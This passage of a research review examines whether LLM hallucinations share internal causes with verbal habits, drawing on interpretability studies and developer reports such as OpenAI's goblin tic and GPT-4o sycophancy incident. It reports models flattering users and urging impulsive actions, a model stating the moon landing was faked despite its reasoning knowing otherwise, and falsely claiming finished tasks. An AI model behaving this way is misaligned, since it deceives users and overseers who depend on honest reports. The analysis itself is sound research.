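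Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Without conversation formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked it the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and did not name a sport. The researchers traced the apology to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these features, and features for known names suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

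The check can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude declined without any intervention.

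This account may not explain every false reference. The models in Naboulsi's citation study fabricated more often when asked about nonexistent works than about obscure ones, even though nonexistent works should be less familiar. The comparison is imperfect because a model can cite an obscure work correctly but not a nonexistent one.

Where the account does apply, it explains hallucination but not overused words or formatting.

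### The decision to answer or abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied what happens in chat models when a question has no answer. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their 3,000 questions included open questions with no definite answer, reading passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

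For each question, they calculated a margin just before the model wrote its first token:

margin = log(P(likeliest token that starts an answer) / P(likeliest token that starts an abstention)).

A positive margin favours answering. In one example the margin was 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

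When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The activations carried information about which questions had no answer, but the models often answered them anyway.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and feed-forward layer a dial between off and on. They tuned the dials to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, then added pressure to turn every dial on or every dial off. They called components that stayed on despite pressure to switch off "commitment-promoting", and those that stayed off despite pressure to switch on "abstention-promoting". Together these made up a median of 5.2% of components. Strengthening them up to threefold had these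 effects:

| Components strengthened | Answered when the question had no answer | Abstained when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Strengthening the abstention components a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers. The commitment components tended to act in earlier layers than the abstention components. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a commitment to answer and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

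Removing the commitment components should, given their label, make models abstain more, but 31.7% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. The tuning method may explain this. It keeps a component on if the component raises the margin more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, regardless of its average effect on the margin. Such a component helps the model distinguish the two kinds of question, so removing it can also stop the model from abstaining when it should.

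The components contain information useful for deciding whether to answer. A small classifier that read them was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins and 69.4% for the same classifier when it read an equal number of other components. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't explain why models give wrong answers to answerable ones.

### Neurons linked to error and compliance

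The best evidence that hallucination shares internal features with another behaviour comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They asked six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They trained classifiers to predict errors from as few neurons (the network's individual units) as possible. The classifiers needed only 0.001% to 0.035% of a model's neurons. On new trivia answers, half of them wrong, they were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers based on random neurons.

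Gao and colleagues next multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Strengthening them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), repeat misleading information from a prompt, abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. The increase was sometimes uneven, as in the smallest model, where the tendency to give in to doubting users rose and then fell.

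The neurons have been interpreted as promoting compliance, which includes guessing. This would be a shared cause of hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. However, sycophancy is a behaviour rather than a prose style, since a model can agree with a mistaken user in plain or flowery prose.

The experiment could easily have missed any overlap between hallucination and style. Gao and colleagues trained the classifier to ignore activity on words outside the factual answer, to avoid selecting neurons that merely produce grammatical text. Most stock phrases also appear outside the factual answer, so this method would tend to exclude any neurons that affect both errors and phrasing.

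The same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and post-training had changed them less than most others. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons originate in pretraining. By contrast, most of the overused words in Juzek and Ward's study became common only after pretraining. But a neuron that predicts errors in a base model may gain its role in compliance later, because post-training can change how the rest of the network uses it.

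### When the first word commits the model

Stock openers could contribute directly to hallucination. Nguyen and colleagues' margin counts any token that doesn't start an abstention as the start of an answer, including "Certainly". Suppose the most likely abstaining token has a 30% chance and the most likely answering token 20%. A model that always picks the most likely token will abstain. If training on cheerful example answers raises "Certainly" to 40% and lowers the other tokens' probabilities, the model will start with "Certainly" instead. It could still continue "but I don't know", so the opener causes a hallucination only if the model tends to follow it with an answer.

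Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that models often stick to an early answer. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator met two conditions, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 was not prime and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it answered that it was not.

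When Zhang and colleagues presented the models' false claims back to them in new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Many of these claims therefore seem to have come from justifying the first word of an answer rather than from a lack of knowledge. The exact figures are less certain because every claim tested was false, so a model biased towards "no" would also have scored well.

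Prompting the models to reason step by step removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. But in about 95% of the remaining errors, the answer included a false claim that the model identified as false when prompted about it separately. Opening with "Certainly!" could also lead to false claims, but Zhang and colleagues studied "Yes" and "No", which constrain the rest of an answer much more. Researchers could test whether "Certainly" has this effect by blocking it as a first word and counting false answers.

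### Confidence, favourite words and formatting

Newer reasoning models can withdraw an early mistake, often with a word such as "Wait". In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, that affects how often this happens. They calculated it from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The direction is the average change in activations once the player satisfies the rule. They interpret it as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed.

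Steering along this direction made the model more likely to predict that its solution to a competition mathematics problem would be correct, and less likely to backtrack. On programming problems, it produced shorter code with fewer comments. Steering the other way produced more backtracking and longer, rambling explanations. Higher confidence therefore went with fewer words, which counts against the idea that this direction causes both confident guesses and padded prose, at least in code.

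Jiang and colleagues next tested something closer to a verbal habit. They used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of the model to pick a favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. After training, the favourite word scored highest along the confidence direction 36% of the time, up from 21%, which is about chance. When they told 20 of the trained models to use their favourite word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote fewer comments and less code, as if steered towards confidence. Unrelated words had no such effect, and words that other copies had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

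So training a preference for a word can change how a model behaves in an unrelated task. If training a preference for "underscore" had the same effect, a model might be less likely to correct a false sentence containing the word. But the experiment measured code length and the number of comments, not false statements. Picking a word from a list is also far simpler than learning from raters' choices between whole answers.

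Researchers have linked hedging to hallucination inside the network more directly than any other feature of wording. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) compares how uncertain a model sounds with how much the meaning of its answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Hallucinations tend to occur when the answers vary but the wording sounds certain. According to Jiang and colleagues, a single direction inside the network controls how uncertain the wording sounds, and changing it reduces hallucination. The link is partly true by definition, since a clearly hedged guess does not count as a hallucination. The finding also provides little evidence about words such as "delve", which express no particular degree of certainty.

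Researchers can also steer formatting and stock phrases. The targets in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) include markdown tables, headings and the phrase "in other words". *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that steering tends to work best for styles that are already common in model output and affect the whole text. Both studies check whether the style appears and whether the text stays coherent. Coherent text can still be false, so these checks don't show whether the direction for headings, for example, also affects hallucination.

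### Why an internal signal may not be the cause

A signal can predict errors without causing them. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activity just before an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. The feature responds to phrases about unknown or undisclosed information in ordinary text. It might cause errors, or it might just be active when a question is hard. The same doubt applies to the signal that a probe used to pick out fabricated citations in Naboulsi's study.

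Steering is better evidence, but it can exaggerate a feature's normal role. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the activations. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude abstain on a question about Michael Jordan. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

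Results also vary from model to model. The familiarity features had weaker effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues' classifier identified fabricated answers about nonexistent things with 97% accuracy in one Llama model but only 43% in another, which is worse than guessing. The direction for emoji use also worked differently in Qwen and Llama. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only commercial model in these activation studies, so current chatbots may well work differently.

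## What developers found in released systems

Developers' reports on their own chatbots describe full-scale training, which academic experiments can't reproduce. But a company chooses what to publish, usually tests its own models, and rarely trains a second copy with only one thing changed, so its reports are more useful for suggesting causes than for isolating them.

### How a reward spread goblins

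OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a reward leading to a verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but OpenAI investigated again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought an even bigger increase.

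Many of the mentions of goblins were in answers to users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Its system prompt contained instructions to be a playful, wise mentor and to undercut pretension through "playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate about 78 times as high as in other answers.

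A prompt that asks for playful language might lead a model to mention goblins without any special training. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that a model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

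An unbiased reward should favour answers with goblins in about half the datasets, so 76.2% suggests a real bias, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward. The goblin itself may not have raised the score, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. The word could have spread in either case, because reinforcement learning makes a highly rewarded answer more likely as a whole, including any words that didn't contribute to the reward.

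This doesn't explain why goblins also became more common without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that their rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward applied only to Nerdy answers can also change other answers. The formula for the best possible model under a reward doesn't capture this, because it gives each prompt its own optimum.

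Suppose "goblin" appeared in 780 of every million Nerdy answers and 10 of every million others. If the first figure doubled to 1,560, the second would rise to almost 20. This pattern would be expected if training raised the network's score for the word by a similar amount under every prompt, because that multiplies a rare word's probability by about the same factor each time. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. But it doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward, so another change during the same training could have raised both rates.

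SFT probably spread the habit further, because developers often reuse one model's answers as training examples for the next. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Comparing GPT-5.5's checkpoints might therefore show the habit appearing during SFT, even though it started with a reward used to train an earlier model.

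In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. It also removed the training reward that favoured them and filtered out training examples with creature words. The fall in March is weak evidence of whether these training changes worked, because Nerdy answers had accounted for two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". And since OpenAI changed both the reward and the examples, we could not tell from a later model without the habit which change had mattered more.

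GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's query clearly calls for it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again, which implies that the habit is still in the model's parameters.

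OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A 175% rise could take a word from one answer in a million to nearly three in a million, or from one in a thousand to nearly three in a thousand. OpenAI also doesn't compare the rates with human writing or measure factual accuracy. The Nerdy prompt also told the model to promote truth and critical thinking, so we can't assume that the personality made answers less accurate. OpenAI already had pairs of answers to the same task, with and without goblins. Fact-checking them would have shown whether the Nerdy reward also favoured false claims.

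The case is good evidence that a reward for style can produce a stylistic artefact without any pressure to guess. The way the habit spread may also matter for hallucination, because if a reward favoured confident guesses under one prompt, guessing could spread to other prompts and then into the next model's example answers. OpenAI did not look for this, but nothing about how the habit spread seems specific to words.

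### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

An earlier incident at OpenAI involved a reward that could more plausibly affect both tone and accuracy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

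According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift.

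Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary reward gives a flattering answer 1 point less than a plain one, and two changes to training each give flattery an extra 0.6. Either change alone leaves the flattering answer 0.4 points behind, but together they put it 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to favour it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

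OpenAI launched the new version after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured success partly by thumbs ratings, the same signal that the new reward was based on, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the trial and the reward.

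OpenAI also discloses that it used its hallucination evaluations more to track progress than to block launches. A model could therefore do badly on those tests and still be released, which is direct evidence about how models were selected for release, at least at one company in early 2025. After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat both hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Its first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

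Rewarding approval can plausibly cause both flattery and false statements, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often gave the higher score to a wrong answer if the user had suggested it. But OpenAI didn't publish the withdrawn version's error rate or how often it used its most common phrases. The incident therefore supports a link between rewarding user approval and an ingratiating manner, but only suggests a link with hallucination.

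### Why o3 made more errors about people than o1

Also in April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Developers often publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, alongside a new model. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares the new models with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people:

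| Model | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucinated | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On questions about people, o3 got more answers right than o1 but hallucinated about twice as often. OpenAI says o3 tends to make more claims overall, which increases the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. The company attributes o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world, and says the results need more research.

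The figures fit the explanation for o3. If they are shares of all the questions, and the models abstained on the rest, o1 abstained on 37% of PersonQA and o3 on only 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 therefore gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 scores 12 points higher if only right answers count, but o1 scores higher, 31 to 26, if each wrong answer also subtracts a point.

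Similarly, when Song and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, their models became less willing to abstain. OpenAI trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning, so a similar reward might explain o3's results. But o1 also went through reinforcement learning, and the system card doesn't break down the rewards for either model. It also doesn't compare the wording of their answers, so it can't show whether o3's readiness to answer came with a change in style.

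### Errors and length from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since begun to measure errors in answers to more realistic prompts, designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. The news site Aigazine reports results for thousands of these prompts from the company's system card for GPT-5.2. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% for the same models. Both shares rose with GPT-5.1, the release after which "goblin" became much more common, and fell with GPT-5.2.

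Answers from GPT-5.1 also seem to have been unusually long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the average length of answers on HealthBench, a test of health advice, along with scores before and after an adjustment for length:

| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
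| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

OpenAI introduced the length adjustment because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.1 had the highest score of the five models before the adjustment and the lowest after it, so a developer choosing by the original score would have picked the wordiest model.

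Wordiness may explain part of the rise in GPT-5.1 responses that contained an error, but not all of it, because the share of individual claims that were wrong also rose.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

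The wording is a little puzzling, because claims can be 23% more likely to be correct only if at most about 81% were correct before. OpenAI may mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. In that case, a model that made a quarter more claims would make about 4% fewer errors (1.25 × 0.77 = 0.96), which is roughly consistent with the small improvement per response. A user who reads the whole answer benefits little from more accurate claims if the model also makes more of them.

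In a separate test on typical ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects false positives, because removing personal details from the conversations may have made some real facts look invented. It planned to investigate further. So the evidence that GPT-5.5 is more accurate is less clear than it looks from the 23% figure alone.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The improvement was especially large when the model had little time to reason. Astra's answers on HealthBench were about as long as Sol's (1,760 characters compared with 1,764), so there is no sign that it made fewer errors just by writing less,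 although the HealthBench prompts were different from the flagged conversations.

Comparing models on flagged conversations may exaggerate progress. If some of the conversations came from the older model, that model had already failed on them. A newer model that was no more accurate overall might still do better on this set, because it would make its mistakes in other conversations. OpenAI warns that absolute error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, but this bias would also affect the comparison between models.

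### Abstention and manner in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes results on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, ahead of all other Claude models except Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, much as o3 had done compared with o1.

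In an automated audit, Anthropic had AI investigators put each model through about 4,100 simulated scenarios. It found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to misrepresent the contents of files or previous messages, or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The model was also less sycophantic. Wrong answers to factual questions became more common at the same time, so even among forms of hallucination, some increased while others decreased.

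Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. When a system prompt steered it that way, it sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false. The model didn't lack the relevant fact, so the bound on errors from one-off facts can't explain such statements.

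In the same audit, Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Mythos 5 on warmth and humour and was more often dismissive or moralising. These scores measure general manner and don't count overused words or formatting, so they can't show whether stylistic artefacts became more or less common.

*Section 7: Impressions*, an online summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic gave the model internal staff discussions about it and asked it to describe its own habits. The list included em dashes, "genuinely", "wedge" and "belt and suspenders", as well as dense prose that assumes the reader shares the model's context. The list is based on staff remarks rather than a count, and Anthropic presents the observations as illustrations, not evidence.

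Mythos Preview was nevertheless fairly cautious about facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same set of summaries, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly on a difficult multilingual test, the lowest share among the models compared, and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. A model can therefore have recognisable verbal habits and still be willing to abstain. "Genuinely" also seems to have been hard to remove, since the system prompt Willison examined for Fable 5.1 still included an instruction to avoid it.

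### Whether errors and style moved together

The developers' figures allow a rough comparison across releases. Each row compares a model with the one in brackets, and the lengths refer to HealthBench:

| Release | Factual errors | Style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (GPT-5) | Incorrect claims rose from 1.1% to 1.5% | "Goblin" rose by 175%; answers 45% longer |
| GPT-5.2 (GPT-5.1) | Incorrect claims fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Answers 37% shorter |
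| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4) | Claims more accurate; responses with an error fell by 3% | Goblins and gremlins more common; answers 2% longer |
| GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Substantially fewer errors on flagged conversations | Answers about the same length |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Claude Mythos 5) | More wrong answers to factual questions; fewer misrepresented inputs | Less warm and humorous |

Only two of these comparisons cover both factual errors and an overused word. Both failures increased in GPT-5.1, but in GPT-5.5 the creature words became more common while individual claims became more accurate. Response length tracked errors more closely in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but not in Astra, which made fewer errors than its predecessor at about the same length.

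Two comparisons are too few to establish a correlation, and every release combined many changes to data, rewards and model design. GPT-5.5 shows that factual accuracy can improve while a stylistic habit remains. This doesn't rule out a shared cause, because a reward might have encouraged both mentions of goblins and false claims while better knowledge reduced false claims by more than the reward increased them. To test for a shared cause, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and measure both failures in each version.
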